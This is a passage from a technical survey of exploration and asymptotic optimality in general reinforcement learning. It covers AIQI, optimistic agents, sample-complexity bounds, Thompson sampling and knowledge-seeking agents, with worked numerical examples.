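The bursts are necessary because, as with the vault, an agent that decides separately at each step whether to explore, with probability 1/t, completes even a two-step test only finitely often. It explores at both t and t + 1 with a probability of about 1/t², so the expected number of further completions after step 1,000 is about 0.001.

An exploration rate of 1/ln t avoids this problem but requires much more exploration. The agent explores at about 79,000 of its first million steps, compared with about 100 for the agent with bursts, and its exploration rate stays above 1% until about step 10^43.

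In small finite Markov decision processes, a fading exploration rate is enough to guarantee convergence. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the usual conditions: the agent must take every action infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often, and must become greedy in the limit. If the state space is large or continuous, the first condition fails and the guarantee is lost. In a general environment, the state is the whole history, which never repeats, so the first condition requires no exploration.

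*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* points out that an agent whose exploration fades more slowly may still miss opportunities that come at even rarer moments. Suppose a door can be opened only at steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where each number is the square of the one before. An agent that explores at a rate of 1/ln t will explore at only about 1.4 of these steps on average over its whole lifetime. The probability that it explores at any of them after step 65,536 is at most 9%. The same result holds for every computable rate that goes to 0 if the opportunities are spaced far enough apart.

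Such failures are compatible with weak optimality but not with strong optimality. With γ = 0.9, a door that opens at step 65,536 is worth almost nothing at step 60,000, so the gap from the optimal value is large only shortly before each opportunity, and its running average still goes to 0.

### Exploring at a constant rate

An agent that explores at a constant rate eventually finds rare opportunities, but it never stops losing reward to exploration. Kim and Lee accept this loss in AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction. AIQI is the first model-free agent with such a guarantee in general environments. It learns how much reward its actions lead to without learning a model of the environment.

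AIQI predicts the return of each available action. The return is the discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. The predictor is a Bayesian mixture of rules that give a probability for each possible return, based on the history and the action. With probability 1 − τ, AIQI takes the action with the highest expected return, and otherwise it picks an action uniformly at random. It doesn't plan ahead, because the returns it learns from already include the results of its later actions.

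The agent knows the return from step t only after H steps, so Kim and Lee use N predictors in turn, where N is at least H. Each predictor's input is the history with a return inserted at every Nth step. For H = 4 and N = 5, the latest return in the input at step 20 is from step 15. That return depends on the rewards at steps 15 to 18, so it is already known.

AIQI's predictions converge along its own behaviour for the same reason as AIXI's. Constant exploration extends this to actions that AIQI rates as bad. For τ = 0.01 and two actions, AIQI takes any given sequence of five actions with a probability of at least 0.005^5, about 3 × 10^−12. A lasting error about what follows that sequence would therefore keep the on-policy error above a fixed positive level, which is impossible because the on-policy error goes to 0. This argument does not work with a fading exploration rate, because the lower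 bound on the sequence's probability would fade too.

Kim and Lee prove the ε-version of strong optimality for AIQI. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, their conditions allow τ = 0.001, M = 1,000, H = 66 and N = 104. Random actions, rounding and the cut-off after H steps then cause a loss of at most 0.006 per step, or 0.06 over the discounted future. The proof allows another 0.02 for prediction errors and 0.02 for the distant future. With two actions, it guarantees ε-optimality only once the predictor's on-policy error has fallen below about 10^−129, although the agent may do well much earlier. A smaller ε requires a different agent with a lower exploration rate, and no single τ makes the gap from optimal value vanish.

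The theorem's main assumption is a grain of truth, which is more demanding for AIQI than for AIXI. AIXI's class only has to contain the true environment, whereas AIQI's predictors must give positive weight to the true probabilities of its returns, which depend on its own policy and therefore on the predictors themselves. Kim and Lee point to a known solution, a reflective oracle, which is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. It randomises some answers to avoid contradictions. The true environment must then belong to the class the oracle can handle. The discount weights must also fall at least about as fast as geometric ones, so that the horizon stays bounded.

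Under these assumptions, constant exploration also prevents the false beliefs behind self-confirming equilibria. Kim and Lee show that if several AIQI agents interact and each has a grain of truth about the others, their policies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In the earlier three-player game, the first two players would occasionally stop at random and see what the third one does.

AIQI learns less than AIXI from someone else's experience. Suppose a task lasts two steps. Choosing action 1 twice gives a reward of 1, choosing it only on the first step gives 0, and starting with any other action gives 0.3. If AIQI watches a player who starts with action 1 but repeats it only 15% of the time, it learns to expect a reward of 0.15 from starting with action 1, so it avoids doing so. An agent with a model of the environment could work out that repeating the action gives a reward of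 1. Kim and Lee use an example like this to prove that AIQI, unlike AIXI, does not satisfy Hutter's self-optimising theorem.

A computable version of AIQI did better than a computable approximation of AIXI given the same computing time in a biased game of rock-paper-scissors, a simplified poker game and a small gridworld, because it didn't have to plan. The AIXI approximation can still reach optimal play with far more computation. These experiments do not test the theorem directly, because the exploration rate started near 1 and fell to a floor of 0.01, M was only 9 or 13, and N equalled H.

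### Repairing Self-AIXI

AIQI grew out of Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI learns one model of its environment and another of its own behaviour, simulates the two together, and takes the action with the highest estimated value. Kim and Lee report that Wyeth, in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025), noted that the proof that Self-AIXI is asymptotically optimal relied on unjustified assumptions. Both models become accurate about what the agent does, but its choices also depend on the values of actions it does not take.

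Kim and Lee repair Self-AIXI by making it choose a random action with constant probability τ. Every action then has probability at least τ divided by the number of actions, and the argument for AIQI applies almost unchanged. The true environment and the agent's own policy must still have positive weight in its two models. As with AIQI, the repaired agent gets only within some ε of the optimum, where ε depends on τ.

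## Optimistic agents and bounds on the number of mistakes

Unlike random exploration, an optimistic agent uses what it already knows about where a better reward might lie. Among the environments that still fit its experience, it picks the one in which it could earn the most and acts as if that environment were the true one. Optimism was already a standard method for Markov decision processes when Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter applied it to general environments in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*. Their *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extended the idea to larger classes. For a finite class of deterministic environments, optimism bounds the total number of mistakes, whereas asymptotic optimality only concerns behavior in the limit.

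### The agent and an example

The agent starts with a finite list of deterministic environments that includes the true one. An environment's promise is the highest value that any policy can reach in it.

1. It finds the environment with the highest promise from the current history, and a policy that achieves this value.
2. It follows that policy and, after each step, strikes out every environment that would have produced a different observation or reward.
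3. When it strikes out the environment it is following, it returns to the first step.

Suppose there are three levers and three candidate environments. Lever A pays 0.5 in all of them.

- In "gold", lever B pays 0 on its first three pulls and 1 on every later pull, and lever C pays 0.
- In "silver", lever B pays 0 and lever C pays 0.3.
- In "plain", levers B and C both pay 0.

Let plain be the true environment and γ = 0.9. The promise of gold is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and the other two have a promise of 0.5, so the agent pulls lever B. It gets 0 three times, as all three environments predict. The promise of gold rises to 0.81, 0.9 and then 1 as the predicted reward gets closer. At step 4 gold predicts a reward of 1, but the agent gets 0 and rules out gold. From then on it pulls lever A. It never finds out whether lever C gives a reward of 0.3 or 0, but it doesn't need to because lever A is better in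 either case.

At the first four steps, the agent's value is 0.17, 0.14, 0.095 and 0.05 below optimal. If we count a gap of more than 0.1 as a mistake, the agent makes two. It would have made none if gold had been the true environment. A Bayes-optimal agent would pull lever B only if it gave gold a weight above 43%. With equal weights on the three environments, it would never pull the lever, and if gold were the true environment, its value would be 0.5 when it could have been 0.73.

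### Counting the mistakes

The example contains the whole argument for the bound. Suppose the agent is following environment ν at history h_t and doesn't strike it out during the next k steps. It then receives exactly the rewards that ν predicts for those steps, and all later steps together hold only a fraction γ^k of the remaining discount weight. Therefore

V_μ^π(h_t) ≥ V_ν*(h_t) − γ^k ≥ V_μ*(h_t) − γ^k,

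where π is the optimistic agent's policy. The second inequality holds because the true environment μ is still on the list and ν has the highest promise on it.

Now let k be the effective horizon H(ε), so that γ^k is at most ε. The gap can exceed ε only if the agent is going to strike out its current environment within the next H(ε) steps. It never strikes out μ, so this happens at most |M| − 1 times, where |M| is the number of environments. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

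(|M| − 1) · H(ε), or roughly (|M| − 1) · ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ).

For ten environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the horizon is 22 steps and the bound is 9 × 22 = 198 steps. The approximate formula that Sunehag and Hutter use gives 207. The bound grows without limit as ε goes to 0, but the agent still becomes exactly optimal. After it rules out an environment for the last time, the inequality holds for every k, so the gap is 0.

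### Optimism with several priors

A similar argument works for Bayesian mixtures. If AIXI's mixture gives positive weight to the true environment, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. If the optimal value under the mixture is also at least the true optimal value from some step onwards, AIXI is asymptotically optimal in that environment. The dogmatic prior instead leads AIXI to expect almost no value from any departure from the fixed policy.

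Sunehag and Hutter therefore give the agent several mixtures, for example one for each universal machine that someone considers natural, and let it follow whichever predicts the most reward. Only one has to be optimistic enough at any step, so adding a dogmatic mixture does no harm. But no finite set of mixtures is optimistic enough in every computable environment, because the agent is deterministic and Lattimore and Hutter's theorem rules out strong optimality for deterministic policies.

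An agent like this is no longer strictly Bayesian. Sunehag and Hutter derive Bayesian decision-making from axioms about which bets to accept. They then weaken the axioms so that an agent may accept any bet that looks favourable under at least one of several probability distributions. They do this because accepting a bet may be the only way to learn its outcome, and the agent can use what it learns in later bets. A Bayes-optimal agent already takes this benefit into account when it plans, so the weaker axioms are meant for agents that cannot plan for their whole lifetime.

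### Noisy environments

For noisy environments, Sunehag and Hutter use the likelihood threshold mentioned earlier. Their agent discards a candidate when the probability it assigns to the history falls below a fraction z of the highest probability any candidate assigns. With z = 0.001 and an arm that really wins 80% of the time, the agent needs about 36 pulls to discard a candidate under which the arm wins half the time.

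This rarely removes the true environment if z is small. For each false candidate, there is a probability of at most z that the history ever becomes 1/z times as likely under that candidate as under the true environment. With ten environments and z = 0.001, the true one therefore stays on the list with probability at least 1 − 9 × 0.001, or 99.1%.

If the true environment stays among the candidates, the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value goes to 0. Every false candidate either drops out or comes to match the true environment in what it predicts the agent will see under its own policy. The agent then earns almost as much as the best remaining candidate predicts, which is at least the true optimum. The leading candidate can change even when no candidate is ruled out, so the agent has to choose it again at every step. The proof handles this by combining the successive leaders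 into a single environment whose predicted reward is at least as high as theirs.

Unlike the deterministic argument, this one doesn't limit the number of mistakes.

### Sample complexity

In *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) had obtained such a limit for noisy environments with a different agent. The sample complexity of a policy is the smallest number Λ such that, in every environment of the class, the policy makes at most Λ mistakes with probability at least 1 − δ.

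Their algorithm, Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL), looks at each step for the remaining candidate's optimal policy whose value differs most between candidates. If the difference is above ε/4, MERL follows that policy for an effective horizon and records the discounted reward it collects. Otherwise it takes one action from the first listed candidate's optimal policy, which must also be nearly optimal in the true environment.

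Each exploration phase tests the candidate with the highest prediction and the one with the lowest. On average, at least one of them is wrong by a substantial amount. MERL adds up each candidate's errors over many phases and rules it out when the sum is too large to be due to chance. It can't compare transition frequencies, as algorithms for small Markov decision processes usually do, because no history occurs twice in a general environment.

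For N environments, the number of mistakes is at most of the order of

N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) · log²(N/(δε(1 − γ))),

with lower-order logarithmic factors left out. In this formula, values are plain discounted sums between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). If one scales them to lie between 0 and 1, the first factor becomes N/(ε²(1 − γ)). For N = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 this is 10,000, but with the constants and logarithms in the proof, and δ = 5%, the guaranteed limit is more than ten trillion steps. The deterministic bound for the same numbers was 198.

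The constants may be loose, but the dependence on N, ε and γ is close to the best possible. Lattimore and colleagues describe what is essentially a slot machine with N arms. In each of N environments, a different arm is slightly better than the rest. Trying one arm reveals little about the others, so an agent has to try each arm often enough to detect a small difference through the noise. Therefore, no algorithm can have a sample complexity below the order of N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) · log(1/δ).

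Many classes are easier because one observation is evidence against many candidates at once. In Markov decision processes, a single transition is evidence about every candidate that assigns it a different probability. The general bound for these processes is exponential in the number of states, although the true dependence is at most quadratic.

Sunehag and Hutter use such structure in deterministic environments by building each environment from laws that predict only some features of the next observation. For example, ten yes-or-no features that never change give 1,024 environments but need only 20 laws, two per feature. Each refutation removes at least one law, and ten laws must remain to describe an environment, so there are at most ten refutations instead of 1,023. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound falls from 22,506 mistakes to 220.

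Sunehag and Hutter also criticise how MERL explores. Suppose the candidates' predicted returns range from 0 to 0.3 for one option and from 0.7 to 0.8 for another. MERL tests the first option because its predictions vary more, whereas an optimistic agent never tries it, because even its highest predicted return is below the second option's lowest. Sunehag and Hutter combine MERL's test for excluding candidates with an optimistic choice of action. They prove a bound like MERL's for agents that look only one step ahead, and conjecture that it also holds for longer horizons.

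### Infinite classes

A finite bound is still possible for an infinite class if the class is compact. Compactness means, roughly, that for every ε a finite number of groups covers the class, and any given policy has nearly the same value in all environments of a group after any given history. A modified MERL tests whole groups, and its bound on the number of mistakes larger than 2ε has the same form, with N as the number of groups.

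The class of all computable environments is not compact, and no finite bound on the number of mistakes holds for all of it. Consider a game in which the agent guesses a bit at each step and receives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first n bits can be anything, and all later bits are 0. There are 2^n such environments, all computable, since a program can simply contain the first n bits. Averaged over these environments, every policy, even a randomising or incomputable one, guesses half of the first n bits wrong, because earlier bits give no information about the next one. Every policy therefore makes at least n/2 wrong guesses on average in at least one of the environments, and its value there is well below the optimum for much of the first n steps. Since n can be arbitrarily large, the number of mistakes can exceed any proposed bound.

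This doesn't rule out a policy that makes only finitely many mistakes in each environment, where the number can depend on the environment. But no deterministic policy achieves this if ε is small. In the earlier pair of plain and vault environments, every deterministic policy has a gap of at least 1/8 infinitely often in one of the two.

An optimistic agent can handle an infinite list of environments by adding them gradually. Sunehag and Hutter's agent keeps a finite working list and counts the steps at which the value of its policy differs between environments on that list. It adds the next environment only when this count is below a budget N(t), which grows without limit. In another version, the budget also limits how many environments the agent may have added.

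If N(t)/t goes to 0, this version is weakly asymptotically optimal in any countable class of deterministic environments. Sunehag and Hutter prove this for agents that look one step ahead and explain how to extend the proof to longer horizons. Each environment added after the true one can cause at most about two effective horizons of mistakes. One comes before the environment is added, because adding it may interrupt the agent's plan, and the other comes before the environment is refuted.

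If N(t) = √t, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 as before, the agent has at most 1,000 environments after a million steps, so it makes at most 44,000 such mistakes, or 4.4% of its steps. After a billion steps, the bound falls to 0.14%. These figures exclude mistakes made before the true environment joins the list. If the true environment is number 20,000, it joins after step 400 million at the earliest. A slower-growing budget means fewer mistakes later but a longer wait for the true environment. The agent can't stop adding environments, because it doesn't know when it has added the true one.

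The agent therefore has no fixed limit on mistakes and is not strongly optimal, since a new environment can always make it explore again. It is still weakly optimal, and it achieves this without the random bursts of exploration that Lattimore and Hutter's agent uses. Sunehag and Hutter could not guarantee even weak optimality in noisy environments. Their agent for these environments keeps all its candidates and waits for their predictions to agree. A new candidate's predictions can take arbitrarily long to agree with the others, so no choice of budget guarantees that mistakes become rare.

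### Promises and traps

All these results compare the agent with the best policy from the history it has reached. Suppose that in silver and plain, the first pull of lever B breaks the machine, and no lever gives any reward after that. The optimistic agent still pulls lever B, because gold still has the highest possible value. At step 1 its value is 0.5 below optimal. From step 2 onwards no policy can get any reward, so the gap is 0. The agent therefore makes only one mistake, compared with two in the harmless version, even though that mistake loses all future reward.

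Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that in some classes the agent with the lowest sample complexity would immediately enter a trap, and they regard this as a failure of the criterion. Sunehag and Hutter likewise point out that an agent could destroy itself, if given the chance, and be optimal from then on.

They reply that no agent can guarantee a good outcome in general environments. In an example of Hutter's, one action leads to maximal reward forever and the other to minimal reward forever, and the agent can't know which is which. They conclude that such bounds show only that an agent learns well from experience, and that one should also require it to act rationally.

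This reply is weaker when the agent has a safe option. With the lever that breaks the machine, a Bayes-optimal agent would keep its 0.5 unless it gave the gold hypothesis a weight above 69%. The optimistic agent would pull the lever even if that hypothesis had a one in a million chance of being true, because its rule for deterministic environments doesn't use probabilities.

The objection does not apply if the optimal value is the same after every history, since no mistake then does lasting damage. For other environments, Sunehag and Hutter suggest adding a pessimistic first stage that rules out any action that leads to disaster in at least one candidate. The optimistic agent then chooses among the remaining actions. In the example, this would rule out lever B, so the agent could not get the reward of 1 if gold is true. In Hutter's example, it would rule out both actions, so the agent would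 have to consider both again.

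## Thompson sampling in general environments

Thompson sampling picks one environment at random, with probability equal to its posterior weight, and acts as if that environment were the true one. An optimistic agent also acts on a single environment, but it chooses the most promising one that still fits its experience, however improbable. Leike and colleagues proved that the Thompson sampling agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in every countable class of environments, including noisy ones, for any discount function.

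### Drawing an environment and committing to it

The agent repeats two steps.

1. It draws an environment ρ from its current posterior.
2. It follows the optimal policy for ρ for H_t(ε_t) steps, and then draws again.

ε_t falls towards 0, so each draw determines the agent's behaviour for more steps than the last. With ε_t = 1/t and γ = 0.9, a draw at step 100 covers the next 44 steps, and a draw at step one million covers the next 132.

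William Thompson proposed this method in 1933 for choosing between two medical treatments. Suppose treatment A has cured two patients out of two, treatment B has failed with its only patient, and every cure rate was equally likely at the outset. The probability that A has the higher cure rate is then 90%. Thompson's rule gives the next patient treatment A with probability 90% and treatment B with probability 10%. One can do this without calculating the 90%, by drawing a possible cure rate for each treatment from the posterior and choosing the treatment with the higher draw.

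Malcolm Strens applied Thompson sampling to Markov decision processes in 2000. His agent draws a process and follows its optimal policy for one episode, or for about as long as the agent needs to plan ahead. In 2010, Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun suggested Thompson sampling for general environments, with a new draw at every step. They proved that the agent's action probabilities converge to those of the optimal policy. As Leike and colleagues point out, the proof requires a finite class of environments and two rather strong assumptions, one about how the posterior behaves and one about how similar the environments are. Leike and colleagues dropped these assumptions and, like Strens, had the agent follow each policy for more than one step.

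The commitment matters for tests that take many steps. The earlier impossibility proof used a plain environment and a vault environment, and with γ = 0.99 the vault opens after 29 "down" actions in a row. If the vault environment has a posterior weight of 0.1, an agent that commits to each draw completes the test on one draw in ten, while an agent that redraws at every step has to draw the vault environment 29 times in a row, which has a probability of 10^−29.

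With a fixed horizon, this is only a delay, though an extremely long one. Under the weights 1/(t(t+1)), the vault opens only if the agent plays down from some step t through step 2t. An agent that draws at every step completes a test starting at step t with probability 0.1^(t+1). If it has not started a successful test before step 10, the probability that it ever will is about one in 90 billion.

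Following one sampled environment for a full horizon can also lose reward. In the slot machine example, the known arm pays 0.5, and there is a 5% chance that the unknown arm always pays 1. A Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.9 never tries the unknown arm, while a Thompson agent tries it after 20 draws on average. If the arm pays 0, the first pull shows that the agent has drawn the wrong environment, but the algorithm has no rule for drawing again early. The agent keeps pulling the arm until the horizon ends, which takes 29 steps for ε_t = 0.05, whereas an optimistic agent would have switched back after one step.

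### Why it is optimal in mean

Leike first gives an informal argument. Some environments offer more reward than the true one. When the agent draws one of these, it follows that environment's optimal policy, gets less reward than predicted, and lowers the environment's weight. Other environments offer less reward than the true one. Following their optimal policies may never produce evidence against them, but the agent finds such evidence when it draws a better environment and earns more than would be possible in them.

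In the example with a rich and a poor environment, one lost gamble lowers the weight of the rich environment to 0.077, and the Bayes-optimal agent then plays safe for ever. The Thompson agent still draws the rich environment about once in 13 draws, and then gambles for 29 steps. If the rich environment is true, the agent wins about 23 of those gambles. Each win multiplies the odds in favour of the rich environment by 4 and each loss divides them by 4, so the odds go from 12 to 1 against it to more than a billion to 1 in its favour. If the poor environment is true, the agent loses about 9 units of reward over a similar stretch, and the results practically rule out the rich environment.

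This argument is easy to make rigorous for deterministic environments. In noisy ones, a disappointing result may be due to chance, so the proof relies on the long-run behaviour of the posterior.

The proof first shows that the posterior converges. Under the mixture's own probabilities, the expected weight of an environment after the next step equals its present weight. In the example above, a gamble moves the rich environment's weight from 0.25 to 0.571 with probability 0.35 and to 0.077 with probability 0.65, which average to 0.25. The weight is therefore a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1. The mixture gives every event at least w(μ) times its true probability, so failure to converge, which has probability 0 under the mixture, also has probability 0 in the true environment. Eventually a finite set of environments holds nearly all the weight,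 and their individual weights hardly change. The true environment is one of them, because its weight almost surely does not go to 0.

By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, the environments that keep their posterior weight make predictions that converge to the mixture's, and so to one another's, under the agent's own policy. The same is true for AIXI, but only for the policy AIXI follows. A Thompson agent's future behaviour includes the optimal policy of each of these environments with a probability that doesn't vanish, so the predictions also converge under those policies.

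Suppose the smallest weight among the survivors is 0.1. An effective horizon that starts between two draws can extend past the next draw, so the proof uses the probability of drawing the same environment twice in a row, which is at least 0.1² = 0.01. Suppose also that two survivors never differ by more than 0.0001 in the probability they give to any event under the agent's own behaviour. Their predictions about any survivor's optimal policy can then differ by at most 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01, because the agent follows that policy over the horizon with probability at least 0.01, and a larger difference would push their predictions about the agent more than 0.0001 apart.

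It remains to compare values. Write π_μ and π_ρ for the optimal policies of the true environment and the drawn one, V_μ(π) and V_ρ(π) for the values of a policy in each of them, and d for the largest difference in value that the remaining disagreement allows. Then

V_μ(π_μ) ≤ V_ρ(π_μ) + d ≤ V_ρ(π_ρ) + d ≤ V_μ(π_ρ) + 2d.

The outer steps hold because each of these policies has almost the same value in both environments. The middle step holds because π_ρ is the best policy in ρ. With d = 0.01, the value of the agent's policy in the true environment is within 0.02 of the optimum, even if ρ is a different environment. The agent may draw an environment from outside the finite set, but the probability of this becomes arbitrarily small. The gap therefore goes to 0 in probability. Since the gap is bounded, this is equivalent to convergence in mean.

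The theorem gives no rate of convergence, because the proof does not establish when the posterior will settle. Leike and colleagues also note that the theorem does not cover classes with a continuous parameter, such as all slot machine arms with a winning probability between 0 and 1. In such classes the true environment usually has prior probability 0, and the proof divides by that probability. If the environment allows recovery from mistakes and the discount function meets mild conditions, optimality in mean also implies sublinear regret.

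### A gap that keeps coming back

Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, using an example they developed with Stuart Armstrong. In the true environment, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 1/2 per step, or step into a corridor for a reward of 0. From the corridor, it can turn back, which takes one more step without reward, or go on to a dead end, from which it needs two steps without reward to get back to the start. For every k, the class also contains an environment in which a door at the end of the corridor is unlocked from step k onwards and leads to rewards of 1.

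As long as the agent stays put after step k, it has no evidence against the environment in which the door unlocks at step k. Its chance of drawing that environment therefore never falls below the environment's prior weight. Eventually it draws this environment or a similar one and goes to check the door. The failed attempt rules out every environment in which the door would already be open, but infinitely many with later unlocking times remain, so the agent checks the door infinitely often.

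After the first step into the corridor, turning back is worth γ/2 in the true environment. Going on is worth at most γ²/2. The agent goes on, because every environment that sends it into the corridor also tells it to continue, and it has committed itself to a whole horizon. The gap is therefore at least

(γ − γ²)/2,

which is 0.045 for γ = 0.9. This happens infinitely often with probability 1, so the gap does not converge to 0 with probability 1.

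A longer corridor makes the effect larger. With γ = 0.99, walking 68 steps to a door is still worthwhile if the door is open. An agent that has taken one of those steps and could still turn back is about 0.24 below the optimum.

The example is compatible with optimality in mean because the visits become so rare that the agent is very unlikely to be in the corridor at any given late step. Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of 1/2 and the environment with unlocking date k has a weight of 1/(2k(k+1)). After a failed visit at step 1,000, the later dates have a total weight of about 0.1%, so the agent needs roughly 1,000 draws before its next visit. With γ = 0.9 and ε_t = 1/t, that takes very roughly 100,000 steps. After a failure at step 100,000, the wait is roughly 15 million steps.

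Leike and colleagues expect that drawing at every step could make Thompson sampling strongly optimal, given strong assumptions about the discount function. An agent that entered the corridor would draw again at the next step and most probably turn back. In his thesis, Leike adds that drawing this often is very inefficient in practice.

### Whether it is weakly optimal

The 2016 paper leaves open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal, although Cohen and colleagues cite it for a proof. Leike's thesis still leaves the question open, and *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, a later summary of the results by Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, again claims only convergence in mean and sublinear regret.

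*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* also calls the agent weakly optimal and adds an intuitive explanation. The agent draws the true environment infinitely often, so environments that are wrong about the optimal policy lose weight. The agent refutes environments that predict too much reward by drawing them and trying their policies, and it tests clearly inferior policies "with diminishing frequency". But the theorem shows only that bad draws become improbable, and optimality in mean does not imply weak optimality.

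With a horizon that grows in proportion to time, the agent can even fail to be weakly optimal. Suppose the discount weights are 1/(t(t+1)) and there are two arms. The first gives reward 1/2, and the second always gives 0 in the true environment. For every k, the class also contains an environment in which the second arm gives reward 1 from step k onwards, with the same prior weights as for the unlocked doors. As in the corridor example, with probability 1 the agent infinitely often draws an environment in which the second arm already gives reward 1.

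Each time, it pulls the second arm for a whole effective horizon. With ε_t = 0.05, a horizon that starts at step t ends at step 20t, by which point the agent has spent about 95% of its steps on an arm that gives no reward. The running average of the gap is then at least 0.22, and a smaller ε_t makes it larger. The average keeps returning to at least this value, so the agent is not weakly optimal in this class. It is still optimal in mean, because such draws become less and less likely.

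An agent that resampled as soon as its observations ruled out its sampled environment would not fail in this example. It would still fail in the vault example under the same weights, because the first evidence there comes only after a run from step t through step 2t. A general proof of weak optimality therefore needs some condition on the horizon, like the one in the proof for BayesExp.

The example does not apply to geometric discounting, the most common case. There, a single draw controls only about a hundred steps out of a million, so unlucky draws should average out. Weak optimality is plausible in that case, but none of these papers proves it.

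### Dogmatic priors and facts that the agent never learns

Under a dogmatic prior, AIXI follows a fixed policy π because departing from it has a low expected value. A Thompson agent does not compare these expected values. If 10% of the prior weight is on environments where departing from π does not lead to permanent zero reward, about one in ten of the agent's early draws comes from these environments. The agent departs from π whenever π is not optimal in the environment it has drawn. Any nonzero reward it then receives rules out every environment in which departing from π leads to permanent zero reward.

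Optimality in mean therefore holds for every universal prior, including dogmatic ones, but a dogmatic prior can greatly delay it. In the bandit where π always pulls an arm that pays 0.2 and the other arm pays 0.8, suppose the true environment has weight 2^−20 before the dogmatic change. If the change cuts that weight to a tenth, the agent may need about ten million draws before it draws the true environment, unless it first draws another environment that also favours the better arm. The much stronger dogma that keeps AIXI on the poor arm from its first step, with ε = 2^−23, raises this to about nine trillion draws.

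The agent takes the same risk if the threat is real. It samples environments according to their posterior probability and ignores how much it could lose by being wrong. In the example where a door hides either treasure or a pit, it eventually opens the door even if the pit has most of the posterior weight.

However, there are many things Thompson sampling never tries, because it only follows policies that are optimal in some environment to which it assigns nonzero probability. In the earlier example with three levers, it never pulls lever C, and leaving that lever alone does no harm. Leike and colleagues therefore call this kind of exploration more reward-oriented than maximising information gain.

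A Thompson agent can do badly when an action is useful only for the information it gives, because it never tries that action. Suppose one of 100 doors gives reward 1 at every step, the others give 0, and a signpost that takes one step to read shows which door is right. In each of the 100 possible environments, the optimal policy is to go straight to the right door, so the Thompson agent never reads the signpost. With equal prior weights, it tries about 50 wrong doors on average, each for a full effective horizon of 29 steps, and so goes more than 1,400 steps without reward. A Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.9 reads the signpost and goes only one step without reward, though both agents are asymptotically optimal here.

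### Posterior sampling since 2025

Researchers who work on Markov decision processes usually call the method posterior sampling. Its guarantees there are sharper and rest on different assumptions. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies finite processes that restart after every episode. It allows any prior, including one under which an observation in one state changes the agent's beliefs about all the others, and does not require positive prior weight near the true process. It therefore covers the continuous classes that the 2016 theorem leaves out. It relies instead on two features that general environments lack. Every visit to the same state and action gives a fresh sample from the same distribution, and each new episode undoes any damage from the last.

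The analysis also draws the true process from the prior, so its guarantee is an average over the prior. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that such averages are convenient because, given the history, the process that the agent draws and the true process have the same distribution. Their optimal values are therefore equal on average, and the agent's expected loss is the average difference between the optimal value in the drawn process and the value its policy achieves in the true one. But an average over the prior can conceal hard cases. If an agent fails completely in one environment with a prior weight of 0.001, its average value falls by at most 0.001. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* lists several later algorithms that add optimism to posterior sampling to deal with hard cases. The theorem of Leike and colleagues holds in each environment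 of the class separately, so it has no such exceptions.

A theorem without Markov assumptions is well suited to environments that contain other learning agents. In his thesis, Leike uses a reflective oracle to construct a class large enough to include the Thompson agents themselves, and shows that such agents converge to approximate Nash equilibria in unknown multi-agent environments. The Bayesian agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe also use such an oracle to model one another, but they are guaranteed to converge only to the subjective embedded equilibria described earlier.

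*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a looser version of the algorithm, which Arumugam and Griffiths built in 2025 from three language models. The agent keeps a written summary of what it knows and what is still uncertain. In each episode, one model turns the summary into a description of a plausible environment, another acts as if that description were true, and the third revises the summary. Replacing the posterior with a summary makes the method tractable but less statistically rigorous. The 2016 proof depends on the true environment keeping a positive weight, and a written summary does not ensure this. If a revision removes the true environment from the summary, the agent may never sample it again.

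## Exploring to gain information

A Thompson agent never reads the signpost that shows which of 100 doors is the right one, but an agent that explores to gain information would read it first. If all doors are equally likely, reading the signpost removes ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats of uncertainty, while trying one door removes 0.056 nats on average. BayesExp and Inq explore in this way, building on earlier agents that ignored reward. Both are asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if their horizons meet certain conditions.

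### Agents that seek only knowledge

In 2011, Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely. It needs no teacher, unlike AIXI, which Orseau therefore did not consider fully autonomous. Aslanides and colleagues point out that knowledge-seeking agents can be implemented in the same way as a Bayes-optimal agent and differ only in what they maximise.

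One version of the information-seeking agent maximises surprise. It receives a reward of ln(1/p) for an observation to which the mixture assigned probability p. Suppose a lever either always yields 1 or always yields 0, with equal probability. The first pull gives the agent ln 2, about 0.69 nats, whatever the result, and every later pull gives it 0.

Seeking surprise works well in deterministic environments, where an agent can be unsure of the next observation only if it is unsure which environment it is in. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), the surprise-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. The agent is optimal for its own goal and ignores reward, so this result does not conflict with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem about deterministic policies.

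When observations are noisy, an agent can be surprised without learning anything. A die that the agent knows to be fair gives a surprise of ln 6, about 1.79 nats, on every throw, but teaches it nothing. If the agent can either throw the die or pull the lever at each step, it throws the die forever and never finds out which kind of lever it has. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau conceded that his agent might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

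### Counting only changes of belief

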